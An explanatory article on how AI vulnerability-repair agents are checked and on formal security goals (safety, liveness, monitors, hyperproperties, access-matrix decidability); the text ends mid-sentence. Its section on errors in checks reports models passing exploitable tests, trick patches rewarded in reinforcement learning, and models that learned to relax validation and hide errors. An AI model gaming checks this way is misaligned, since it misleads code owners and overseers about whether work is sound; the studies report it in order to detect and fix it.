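# Specifying security goals for AI systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities

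## What these AI systems do and why they need a checkable goal

AI systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities are language models with programming tools. They search source code for flaws that an attacker could use, trigger each flaw to show it is real, and write a code change that removes it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer such systems as products. People have long done this work by hand, and an experienced reviewer draws on a good deal of unwritten knowledge about what a program is for and who should be able to do what with it. An automated system that accepts or rejects a repair within minutes has only the part of that knowledge that someone has written in a form a program can test.

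A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program break one of its security goals. By this definition, whether code is vulnerable depends on what its security goals are.

### A document server with one missing check

A company runs a document server. Users log in and request documents by number. When Bob asks to view document 17, which belongs to Alice, the server looks in a table of permissions, finds no entry for Bob and refuses. Separate code handles requests to export a document as a PDF. Its programmer forgot the permission lookup, so Bob can get document 17 by asking for it as a PDF.

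Whether that is a vulnerability depends on what the company wants. If every employee may read every document, the export path works correctly and the refusal on the view path is the bug. The source code contains hints about what the company wants, including a strong one in the lookup on the view path, but they are not enough to be certain.

Part of the answer belongs in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and what the defender wants to protect. For the document server, the attacker might have an ordinary account and be able to send any request over the network, but be unable to read the server's disk or steal Alice's password. The company might want to keep each document's contents from anyone not listed for that document in the permission table.

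Two more terms make such statements exact. The state of a program is everything that determines what it can do next: its memory, its position in the code, and its open resources, such as files and network connections. A trace is the sequence of states in one run. In the relevant trace, Bob logs in and asks for the PDF, and the server loads document 17 into memory and sends him a reply containing Alice's text. Security goals are claims about traces, whether they forbid an event, require one, or compare several runs.

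A specification is a precise statement of what a program, or a change to it, must and must not do. For the server, one might write that no reply to a user contains text from a document that the permission table does not let that user read. This leaves open whether a document's title counts as its text, and what should happen to an export that Bob started a minute before he lost his permission. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, describes the same difficulty for machine learning in general. Designers can describe some tasks exactly, but for many others they struggle to express what they intend in precise, mathematical language.

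### From suspicion to patch

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a shell, a code editor and a test runner. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes a cycle in which the agent observes the state of its task, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result before choosing the next one.

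AI models can find flaws with little instruction. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model had first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file of constants rates a 1, while code that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins can rate a 5. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files, starting with the highest rated.

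OpenAI's agent Aardvark, which the company renamed Codex Security in March 2026, starts by writing a threat model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, it analyses the whole code repository to produce this model, then scans new code changes against it. The threat model is the agent's own interpretation of what the project is meant to protect, so a mistake in it would carry over into every later step. Google's agent CodeMender lets the user supply this kind of information at every stage, according to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*.

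An agent reading the document server's code might notice that the view path calls the permission lookup but the export path does not, and suspect a vulnerability. To confirm the suspicion, it builds a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability. Many papers and product manuals call this a proof of concept. Here the PoV needs only two requests, one to log in as Bob and one to ask for document 17 as a PDF.

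An exploit goes further and uses the vulnerability for an attacker's purpose, for instance with a script that tries every document number and downloads all the documents. An exploit can be much harder to build than a PoV. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that lets a crafted video make the program write a few bytes outside its proper memory and crash. They thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from this flaw.

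To establish that a PoV has worked, the agent needs a check, an automatic procedure that returns pass or fail for a finding or a patch. Researchers call this check an "oracle". For memory errors, the usual check is a sanitizer, which is code added at compile time that stops a program when it commits a known kind of error, such as reading outside a buffer. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because sanitizers clearly separate real bugs from imagined ones. Sanitizers also help with fuzzing, which means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs to provoke failures. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source projects since 2016.

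None of this helps with the document server. When Bob exports document 17, the server reads valid memory, does not crash and sends a well-formed PDF. The only problem is that Bob receives it, and no tool can flag that without a statement of who may read what.

Once the agent has a working PoV, it writes a patch, a change to source code meant to remove the vulnerability. According to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*, CodeMender then applies the patch to a copy of the source code, builds the project, runs the project's tests, and runs the PoV again to confirm that it no longer succeeds. The tests are mostly regression tests, which existed before the patch and check that old behaviour still works, for example that Alice can still export her own document. If a check fails, an agent can revise the patch and try again. If everything passes, it submits the patch, usually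 to a person. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) write in *Now in preview* that developers review and approve each CodeMender patch before it enters the repository.

OpenAI's procedure has the same core and adds a search for nearby ways around the patch. According to OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings*, the agent may look up missing technical details in the repository, but it should ask before guessing a product policy or an intended security invariant (a condition that must hold throughout every run). In the document server example, whether Bob may export Alice's documents is a product policy, so the agent should ask about it.

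Together, these steps approximate what the owner wants from a repair. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler says a fix should remove the vulnerability fully, introduce no new one and leave the program's functions intact. Rerunning one PoV only partly checks that the vulnerability is gone, and Wheeler warns that blocking an exploit is not a full repair.

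Developers report that these systems are already widely used. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits (recorded changes to code) in over 30,000 codebases since March. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company gave about 50 partner organisations access to Mythos Preview and ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic also made a separate product, Claude Security, available to all its Enterprise customers in spring 2026, after trials at hundreds of organisations (*Claude Security is now in public beta*). Google opened CodeMender to customers in July and, that same month, began attaching its patches to the reports that OSS-Fuzz sends to C and C++ projects (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). By November, OpenAI was also advertising scans that run automatically alongside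 a project's other tests (*Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*).

### Where an error in the goal does its damage

Developers use a stated goal, and the checks that stand in for it, to accept or reject work inside the loop, to score models on benchmarks, and to reward models in training. A mistake in either does different harm in each use. Suppose the check for the export flaw consists of the PoV and the old regression tests. A patch that only stops Bob from exporting document 17 would pass, but Carol could still export that document and Bob could still export document 18.

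Inside the loop, the result is one bad patch in one codebase. The company closes the finding and believes the export path is safe, which may be worse than having an open finding. But a reviewer who reads the change has a fair chance of spotting such a crude trick. A check can also be too strict. If it requires one particular error message, for example, it will reject sound patches, and the agent will waste its remaining attempts on a problem it has already solved.

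Errors in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, put no server at risk, but they can mislead people who use the scores to compare systems. CyberGym measures whether agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. In June 2026 OpenAI reported a CyberGym score of 85.6% for its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber and 81.8% for the general model GPT-5.5, a gap small enough that a modest number of faulty tasks could matter. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that the developers corrected flawed CyberGym environments before using the benchmark. Scores from the corrected and uncorrected versions are not strictly comparable.

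Loose checks may also favour some results over others. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that on a benchmark of ordinary bug fixes, models passed tasks with exploitable tests more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Rajan attributes most of that gap to those tasks being passable at all, so it is not a clean measure of undeserved credit.

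Training is where a faulty check can do the most lasting harm. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, a check assigns each attempt a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* gives the arithmetic for one common method. The model makes 16 attempts at each task. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0, and its "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it, is that reward minus the average reward of the group. (The developers then adjust these values for quality and length.)

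Suppose 4 of 16 patches for the document server pass, and three are sound while the fourth is the trick with Bob and document 17. The group average is 4/16 = 0.25, so every passing patch, including the trick, gets an advantage of +0.75, and every failing one gets −0.25. If the task is harder and only the trick passes, the average falls to 1/16, about 0.06, and the trick gets about +0.94. Training then reinforces only the trick on that task, and more strongly than before. A sound patch that the check wrongly rejects gets a negative advantage, so training pushes the model away from the right answer.

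Habits learned this way can reach beyond one task. The MiMo developers compared models trained on coding tasks with and without a second grader that judged the quality of passing patches. Models trained without it increasingly relaxed validation and hid errors instead of handling them. Those were general programming tasks, but relaxed validation in a program that faces attackers can itself be a vulnerability. Rajan's audit found a similar problem in the training data of an open coding agent, where a patch that had passed its tests left a login-token service without its checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method. The reviewers that judged this patch wrong were language models, working from differences that Rajan had confirmed by running the code.

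Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that hardening the checks before training misses weaknesses that appear only as the model improves. They propose repairing the checks during training.

### The verdict comes before the outcome

All three uses have a short horizon, meaning that the task is finished and judged within minutes or hours. According to Google Cloud, CodeMender users can cap the verification of a finding at 15 or 30 minutes, and a finding that the agent has not confirmed by then stays open. Several early users of Claude Security went from scan to applied patch in a single sitting.

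The owner of the document server cares whether anyone attacks the export path, whether the patch holds when they do, and whether it survives the next rewrite of the export code. Those outcomes come later. Even getting a patch to the people who need it takes longer than the loop does. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, finders keep a vulnerability private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

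A patch can also pass every check and enter the main codebase without protecting anyone yet. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that when the company ran a security drive across its own systems, follow-up checks found a gap between the patches its engineers had merged and the fixes running on its machines. The design that came out of the drive includes a retest after deployment. Google Cloud's *Manage sessions and export reports* lists "reopened" among the states of a CodeMender finding. This state applies when CodeMender has marked a vulnerability as fixed or dismissed and a later scan detects it again, either because someone undid the patch or because the patch never worked.

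## Safety, liveness and comparisons between runs

The owner of the document server might want three things: no user ever receives text from a document that the permission table does not let that user read, every valid request eventually gets an answer, and Bob's replies do not depend on the contents of documents he may not read. These goals need different evidence. A recording of one run can show a leak. No recording, however long, can show that an answer will never come. Checking whether Bob's replies depend on documents he may not read requires comparing at least two runs.

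### Goals as sets of traces

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. From here on, "safety" has only this meaning. The paper deals with programs made of several processes that run at once, whose steps can occur in too many different orders to test them all.

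In one of the paper's examples, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b of them, and another process takes them out. The safety property is that n, the number of messages in the buffer, always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport proved it by attaching a condition to each point in the two programs, then showing that the conditions hold at the start and that no single step of either process can make them false. The proof does not establish that any message ever arrives, because two processes that stay idle also satisfy the property by keeping n at 0.

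In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider gave the definitions that researchers still use. They treat every trace as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if a run ends. A property is a set of infinite traces, and a program satisfies it if every trace the program can produce is in the set. For example, "never leak" is the set of all traces in which no reply contains forbidden text.

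Write Inf for the set of all infinite sequences of states, Fin for the set of all finite ones, and σᵢ for the first i states of a trace σ. A property P is a safety property if

∀σ ∈ Inf: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ Inf: σᵢβ ∉ P

In words, every trace that breaks the property reaches a point after which no continuation β can undo the violation. In the export example, that point comes when the server sends Bob the PDF of document 17. The company can revoke his account or delete his copy afterwards, but the trace will still contain the leak.

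P is a liveness property if

∀α ∈ Fin: ∃β ∈ Inf: αβ ∈ P

In other words, any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. "Every valid request is eventually answered" fits this definition because, however many requests are waiting at the end of a finite run, one can append states in which the server answers them all. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives a simpler example, the property that a variable x equals 3 at some time. Any finite sequence can be made to satisfy it by appending a state in which x is 3.

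The continuation β does not have to be something the actual program could do. A server with a bug that makes it ignore Alice forever will never produce the states that would satisfy the goal, but the definition classifies the goal, which is the same whether or not the server has the bug.

### Splitting a goal into its two parts

Many goals are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the owner wants Alice to get her PDF, and wants nobody else to get a copy before she does. A trace fails this goal if Bob gets a copy first, which can be detected as soon as it happens. A trace also fails if nobody ever gets a copy, but this can't be detected at any point in the run because Alice might still get hers later.

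Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, in which safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, but the argument also works in elementary terms.

For any property P, let C be the set of traces whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. Every trace in P is also in C. C is a safety property because any trace outside C has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, so every other trace with that beginning is also outside C.

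C may contain traces that are not in P, which fail even though nothing irreparable happens in them. Let L be the set of all traces except these. Every trace in P is in both C and L, and every trace that is in C but not in P is excluded from L, so the intersection of C and L is exactly P.

It remains to show that L is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence α. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, then all infinite continuations of α are outside C, so none of them is a leftover and all of them are in L. In both cases α has a continuation in L, as liveness requires.

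For Alice's PDF, C is "nobody gets a copy ahead of Alice". The traces that satisfy C but violate the full property are those in which nobody ever gets a copy, so L is "somebody eventually gets a copy". Together, C and L imply that Alice is the first recipient. Most people would have written the liveness part as "Alice eventually gets her PDF", which also works because the split is not unique.

A goal can be divided in many ways, some of them bad. Alpern and Schneider also proved that, as long as a program has at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, if a and b are two different states, "never leak" can be split into the goals "either the server never leaks or it ends up in state a forever" and "either the server never leaks or it ends up in state b forever". A run that has leaked could still end up in either state forever, so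 no finite run refutes either goal by itself. But it can't end up in both, so the two goals together mean "never leak". Someone who tested the goals separately would wrongly conclude that "never leak" is untestable, even though any run that leaks refutes it.

### What a test run can settle

A test runs a program for a finite time, so it produces only the beginning of a trace. One such beginning can refute a safety property. Running a PoV produces one, and the PoV for the export flaw is enough to show that the server breaks "never leak". No finite beginning can refute a liveness property, because by definition every beginning can be continued so that the property holds. Passing tests prove neither kind of property, since a later input might cause a leak or a later request might wait forever.

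A partial exception arises when a tester knows the rest of the trace. If the server process has exited and nothing will restart it, any unanswered request will stay unanswered. Similarly, a deterministic program that returns to exactly the same state and receives no new input will repeat the same loop forever. In both cases the tester relies on knowledge of the program and the machine as well as the recording.

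In practice, testers use a timer. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes fuzzing utility programs written by AI agents, where a program failed only if it crashed or hung. Testers have to decide how long to wait before calling a program hung, and the result can be wrong in either direction. According to the study, random input to a shell may start a command such as "yes", which runs indefinitely. A shell that waits for that command is working correctly, but a simple timer would mark it as hung.

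Safety goals are much easier to test than other goals, but they are not enough on their own. A server that exits as soon as it starts satisfies "never leak", because its only trace repeats one state forever and it never sends a reply. An agent given only this goal could get full marks by shutting the server down, and patches that disable a feature are a milder version of the same thing. The same problem affects every safety property, because a program satisfies the property if all its traces are in the set, and removing traces from such a program can never cause a violation.

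Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a shop policy under which, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. A seller who takes the money and then does nothing complies with this policy. The customer would prefer a policy under which payment guarantees service, but that is not a safety property.

Liveness goals have the opposite weakness. A server that sends any document to anyone who asks will answer every valid request. The owner therefore needs both a safety goal and a liveness goal, and needs a way to check the liveness goal, which tests cannot refute.

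### Adding a deadline

The usual way to turn a liveness goal into a safety property is to set a deadline. For example, "every valid request is eventually answered" becomes "every valid request is answered within two seconds". Any trace that breaks the new goal has a finite beginning in which a valid request arrives and more than two seconds pass without an answer. No later event can repair that, so one timed run can show that a system violates the goal.

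The deadline may be closer to what the owner meant than "eventually", which allows an answer after a year, too late for Alice. But the number is somewhat arbitrary, and a check that enforces it strictly will reject a patch that, for good reasons, makes a large export take 2.1 seconds.

Under Alpern and Schneider's convention, a run that ends repeats its last state forever. If the only clock is part of the server's state, it stops when the server stops, so the two seconds never run out and the stopped server passes. The state therefore has to include an outside clock and the requests that arrive over the network. Schneider's paper similarly contrasts a limit in seconds with a limit in execution steps. A program that stops takes no more steps, so a stopped server would also stay within a limit on steps.

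Virgil Gligor proposed in the 1980s that waiting time should define denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable. In *A Formal Specification and Verification Method* (1988), Yu and Gligor wrote that one group of users denies service to another when it makes the service unavailable for longer than the intended and advertised waiting time. This definition can't be applied to a system that advertises no limit, and Yu and Gligor observed that time-sharing systems of their day rarely stated one. Users had only an implied promise that they would each get a turn eventually. Where a maximum waiting time does exist, they wrote, denial of service can always be detected by starting a timer with each request, set to the maximum waiting time plus the longest time the service itself can take.

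Yu and Gligor thought that denial of service could violate liveness, safety or both. It violates liveness when some users prevent others from making progress for an arbitrarily long time, and safety when they cause others to receive wrong results.

They also argued that no service can prevent denial of service on its own. A user who requests many resources and never releases them can starve everyone else, even if the service schedules requests fairly. Their solution was "user agreements", rules that every user must obey when calling the service. But an attacker has no reason to obey them. If Bob can start a thousand exports and leave them all open, the owner cannot promise Alice an answer within two seconds unless something limits how many exports Bob can hold open. So the threat model for an availability goal has to state how much load the attacker can create, which the "never leak" goal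 did not require.

### What a monitor can enforce

Instead of testing the server before release, the owner could run a monitor alongside it that checks each step before the server takes it and ends the run if the step would break the policy. Many firewalls and operating-system protections work roughly this way. Schneider's paper shows that three limits on a monitor's information and actions determine which policies it can enforce.

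The monitor observes only one run, so the policy must judge each run separately. The monitor cannot observe future steps, so it must stop the program if the run so far is unacceptable, even if later steps would have corrected the problem, because the program might end before taking them. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any policy meeting these three conditions is a safety property. A monitor that can only stop a program therefore cannot enforce "every valid request is eventually answered".

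Schneider's simplest example is a policy against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. That state has no transition for a send, so an attempted send ends the run. A monitor for the document server would keep a copy of the permission table and check it before the server sends any document.

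Such a monitor would have stopped Bob's export, provided it recognised the export as a way of sending a document. Schneider pointed out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that whoever writes the policy must find them all and include them in the definition of "send". The programmer who forgot the lookup on the export path could easily forget to include that path in the monitor too.

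Schneider also noticed that such a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds, because time passes even if it stops the program. Basin, Jugé and colleagues made this precise in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

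One of their policies requires a delivery within 3 time units of every request. Suppose a request is followed by three ticks. The run is still acceptable because the delivery could come next, and a monitor must not stop acceptable runs. But the next event could also be a fourth tick, which would break the policy and which the monitor cannot prevent. The deadline is a safety property, but the monitor can only report the violation after it has happened.

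Another of their policies forbids any login for at least 3 time units after a failure. This policy also involves a clock, but a monitor can enforce it because the event that breaks it is a login, which the monitor can block until it has counted enough ticks.

Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold. First, every violating run must reach a point after which no continuation is acceptable, and the action that brings it there must be one the monitor can prevent. Second, a computer must be able to decide whether a given finite run still has an acceptable continuation. Third, the empty run, in which nothing has happened yet, must be acceptable. An algorithm can check whether a policy is enforceable if the policy is written as a finite-state machine, but no algorithm can do so in general if the machine also has an unlimited stack.

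An enforcer that can act as well as stop the program can enforce more than one that can only stop it. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) deals with systems in which halting or delaying is not feasible, so the enforcer has to anticipate violations and correct the system's behaviour immediately. On the document server, a wrapper could send "please try again later" whenever a request had waited 1.9 seconds. This would meet the two-second deadline only if the owner's specification counts such a message as an answer, in which case the server could meet the deadline without ever exporting a document.

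### Goals about several runs at once

Suppose someone has repaired the export path. The server also has a search box that reports how many documents contain a given word, including documents the user may not open. Bob searches for "merger" and gets the reply "1 match". The reply contains no text from Alice's document, so the server has not broken the rule against sending forbidden text. But Bob now knows that a document he cannot see mentions a merger, and he can learn more by searching for other words.

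This server violates noninterference, a goal that Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes it as requiring that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. A suitable version for the document server is that Bob gets the same replies in any two runs that differ only in the contents of documents he is not allowed to read.

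A set of acceptable traces cannot express this. In this example, each trace records only what document 17 contains, what Bob searches for and what reply he gets. In trace A, document 17 mentions a merger and Bob's reply is "1 match". In trace B, document 17 does not mention a merger and his reply is "0 matches".

No set P of acceptable traces lets us define a secure server as one whose traces are all in P. A broken server that always replies "1 match", whatever the documents contain, reveals nothing about them. It can produce trace A, so P would have to contain A. A server that always replies "0 matches" also reveals nothing, and it can produce trace B, so P would have to contain B too. But the leaky server produces only A and B, so it would count as secure. Someone who looks at a single trace therefore cannot tell whether it came from a server that leaks.

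Clarkson and Schneider's solution was the hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all traces the system can produce is one of its members. Ordinary properties are a special case, since a property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains exactly the subsets of P.

Researchers have since developed logics for writing such goals down, and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys them. In one called HyperLTL, a strict form of the goal for the document server takes one line:

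∀π ∀π′: (l(π) ↔ l(π′)) → G (o(π) ↔ o(π′))

Here π and π′ are any two traces of the system, l is the public input, o is the output the observer sees, and G means "at every moment". If two runs start with the same public input, their visible outputs must agree throughout. This goal is called observational determinism because the system must look deterministic to someone who cannot see the secrets.

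Hyperproperties can also describe requirements that don't involve secrecy. Requiring the mean response time over all runs to be under one second is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast, whereas requiring the mean within each run to be under one second is an ordinary property. Checking a service contract that promises an average may therefore take evidence from many runs, while a single late response is enough to show that a two-second deadline was violated.

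A patch that only removes possible behaviours can make a program violate some hyperproperties that it satisfied before, which cannot happen with ordinary properties. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that chooses unpredictably whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on it. If a programmer then removes options until the system always outputs the secret bit, every remaining behaviour was allowed before, but the system now reveals the secret.

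Observational determinism does not have this problem, because if every pair of traces in a set agrees, so does every pair in any subset. Clarkson and Schneider proved that any safety hyperproperty that holds for a set of traces also holds for its subsets. "Safety hyperproperty" is their term for one whose violations can always be seen in a finite number of finite traces.

### Running two copies side by side

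Two finite runs are enough to expose the search leak, so a test can detect it. Clarkson and Schneider call a goal k-safety if every violation can be shown with at most k finite runs. They proved that each k-safety goal has a corresponding ordinary safety property, and that a system satisfies the goal exactly when k copies of it, running side by side, satisfy the property. The two-copy construction, known as self-composition, is older than the general theorem.

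To test the document server, a tester starts two copies with the same accounts, permission table, clock and random seeds. Document 17 mentions a merger in one copy and a picnic in the other. The test sends both copies the same requests, logged in as Bob, and stops with an error if the replies differ. A single search for "merger" exposes the leak.

The same test would have caught the original export flaw, because the two PDFs would contain different text. The test doesn't need a definition of "text from a document", which the earlier specification left unclear for titles. If the owner wants titles kept secret, the tester gives document 17 a different title in each copy. The tester still needs to know that Bob is not allowed to read document 17.

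*Hyperfuzzing* (2023) gives a short example. The function isLarge takes a public number and a secret number, and returns 1 if the secret is greater than 2 and 0 otherwise. A wrapper calls it twice with the same public number but different secrets, and asserts that the results are equal. With 0 as the public number and 1 and 3 as the secrets, the calls return 0 and 1, so the assertion fails and these three inputs demonstrate that isLarge leaks information about the secret.

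Ordinary testing tools can detect a failed assertion. Fuzzers usually find violations of safety properties by looking for single traces that end in a crash, but *Bridging the Gap* (2024) points out that this method cannot verify noninterference. Self-composition makes violations detectable by crashing on purpose. In the version that *ct-fuzz* (2019) describes, the combined program runs the two copies in isolation. It halts without crashing if the runs are not comparable, for instance because their public inputs differ, and crashes if they are comparable but an observer could tell them apart. If the original program cannot crash by itself, it is secure exactly when the combined program cannot crash.

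The comparison can cover running time and other observations as well as the text of replies. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) discusses an earlier tool, DifFuzz, which searches for one public input and two secrets that lead to different observations, such as different running times. Timing leaks can be hard for a fuzzer to find. The paper's example is a function that sleeps for a time computed from the secret and the attacker's guess. Its code has only one path, so a fuzzer that looks for new paths gets no feedback when the waiting time changes, even though that time varies widely.

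Self-composition has several practical weaknesses. Real servers put timestamps and random session tokens in their replies, which will differ between the copies unless the tester holds them constant or masks them. A mask that is too broad may hide a real leak. A passing test covers only the pairs of secrets that the tester tried. Two servers that never reply also pass, so a useless program can satisfy this goal as easily as it could satisfy "never leak".

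Doubling the program also makes it harder to analyse. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) reports that Terauchi and Aiken found self-composition problematic because the combined program is full of symmetry and redundancy, and that they proposed a transformation to reduce it. Monitoring a live system for such leaks also takes a lot of memory and computation. If users' sessions come one after another, the monitor in the basic method Finkbeiner describes has to keep the earlier traces and compare each new one with them, and the number of traces can grow without limit.

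For some goals, no fixed number of copies is enough. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, any k−1 of which are useless, and the goal is that it never outputs all k, even across separate runs. For a given k, showing a violation can take up to k runs. If the goal has to hold for every k, there is no upper limit on the number of runs needed, although each violation is still finite.

Testing cannot settle some other goals at all. Generalised noninterference, a version of noninterference for systems with random behaviour, requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public inputs and outputs of the other. If the third run has not appeared after a million tests, it may still appear in the next one, so finite testing can never refute the goal. A tool can instead check the goal by analysing a finite model of the system. According to Finkbeiner,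 each additional switch between "for every run" and "there is a run" in the goal makes this check exponentially harder.

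## How unauthorised states are defined

The simplest security goals can be checked by looking at a single state of the system, without a second run or a record of the past. *Security Policies*, a set of lecture slides from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives the textbook definition from Matt Bishop's *Computer Security*. A security policy is a statement that divides the states of a system into authorised and unauthorised ones. A secure system starts in an authorised state and cannot enter an unauthorised one. A breach of security occurs when a system enters an unauthorised state.

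A trace satisfies the policy if all its states are in A, the set of authorised states. A goal of this form is an invariant, like Lamport's rule that a buffer never holds fewer than 0 or more than b messages. Invariants are the simplest safety properties, since the first state outside A violates them. They also suit proof by induction, which Lamport used for the buffer.

The document server is in an unauthorised state if a reply addressed to Bob contains text from document 17 while the permission table has no entry letting Bob read it. The export flaw puts the server in such a state only briefly. Once the server has sent the PDF and cleared its memory, its state may be the same as before Bob's request, so a tool that inspected the server once a minute would probably find nothing wrong.

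Other safety properties depend on the past. Schneider's policy against sending messages after reading a file allows a send only if no file has been read earlier in the run. This policy can still be written as an invariant if the state includes the monitor's record of past reads. The policies the definition can express therefore depend on what the state contains.

### Who can end up with which right

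The permission table changes over time, so the owner also needs to know which tables the server could reach from the current one. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* using an access matrix. The matrix has a row for every subject (a user or a running program) and a column for every object (a file or another subject), and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks for certain rights in certain cells and, if all are present, carries out a short sequence of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object.

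In their main example, anyone may create a file and becomes its owner. An owner may give any user, including themselves, the right to read, write or execute the file, and may take these rights away again. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, then lets Joe execute Code and read Data. Leaving out the empty columns for the two users themselves, the matrix is now:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
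| Joe | execute | read |

Before sharing Data, Sam might want to know who could end up with the right to read it. Harrison and colleagues say that a command leaks a right if it enters that right in a matrix cell that did not contain it. Leaks are not necessarily bad, since sharing a file is a leak. To get a useful answer, Sam should delete himself and anyone else he trusts from the matrix, then work out what the remaining users could do.

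With Sam gone, nobody owns Data, and no command makes anyone the owner of an existing file. Only an owner can give rights away, so Joe can never gain the right to write to Data or pass on his right to read it. But he can create his own file and give himself the right to read it, which enters "read" in a new cell. A search for any leak of "read" would turn up this harmless event, so Sam has to ask about Data specifically.

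Now suppose an administrator adds a command that lets anyone who can read a file share it with a colleague. The matrix is the same as before, but Sam's grant to Joe could now spread to everyone.

Sam can settle his question by reading a few commands, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can settle it for every system. They showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each tape cell in use becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps them in order. The symbol on a cell becomes a right that its subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject whose cell the machine is reading.

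Every rule of the Turing machine then becomes one or two commands, which test for the current state and symbol, delete them and enter their replacements. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict for all Turing machines whether this will happen.

A program that tries every sequence of commands will eventually find a leak if one is possible, but it may search forever if none is. This rules out a general tool that always gives the right answer, though someone can still prove that one particular system is free of leaks, as Sam did.

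The question is decidable for several restricted models. Without commands that create subjects or objects, only finitely many matrices are possible, so an algorithm can explore them all. Harrison and colleagues showed that this restricted case is complete for polynomial space, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them too, but not necessarily in a useful amount of time.

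The question is also decidable if every command performs only one operation. A command then can't both create an object and give anyone rights over it, so new objects start out indistinguishable and a leak never requires more than one new subject. This limits the length of the shortest route to a leak. With two users, two files and four kinds of right, a right that can reach a new cell can do so within about 60 commands. But the restriction excludes even Sam's system, where creating a file also makes its creator the owner.

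According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from Bishop's textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the take-grant model in 1976. It has a small fixed set of rules for passing rights along, and the problem can be decided in time proportional to the system's size. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a Purdue lecture, notes that the problem remains undecidable in general even for systems that never delete rights.

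### System Z

Tripunitara and Li found and repaired an error in the 1976 proof about commands with one operation in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, and the result still holds. Their counterexample to the original argument is a system with two commands and one subject, which starts with a right r over itself. The first command deletes r, and the second enters it again. Running them in that order counts as a leak because the second command enters r in a cell that lacked it. But the system ends in the state where it began, and the subject never holds a right it did not hold at the start.

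On the document server, this would be like Alice revoking Bob's access to a document and Bob restoring it himself. The permission table is then the same as when Alice was happy with it, so under a policy that only classifies tables, no breach has occurred.

This weakness caused a dispute over the best-known formal model of security, which Bell and LaPadula developed in the 1970s for computers that hold military secrets. McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, sets out its definition of a secure state. Every file has a classification, and every subject has a clearance and a current level no higher than that clearance. The state also includes an access matrix and a list of who currently has which file open, and for what purpose. It is secure if it meets three conditions:

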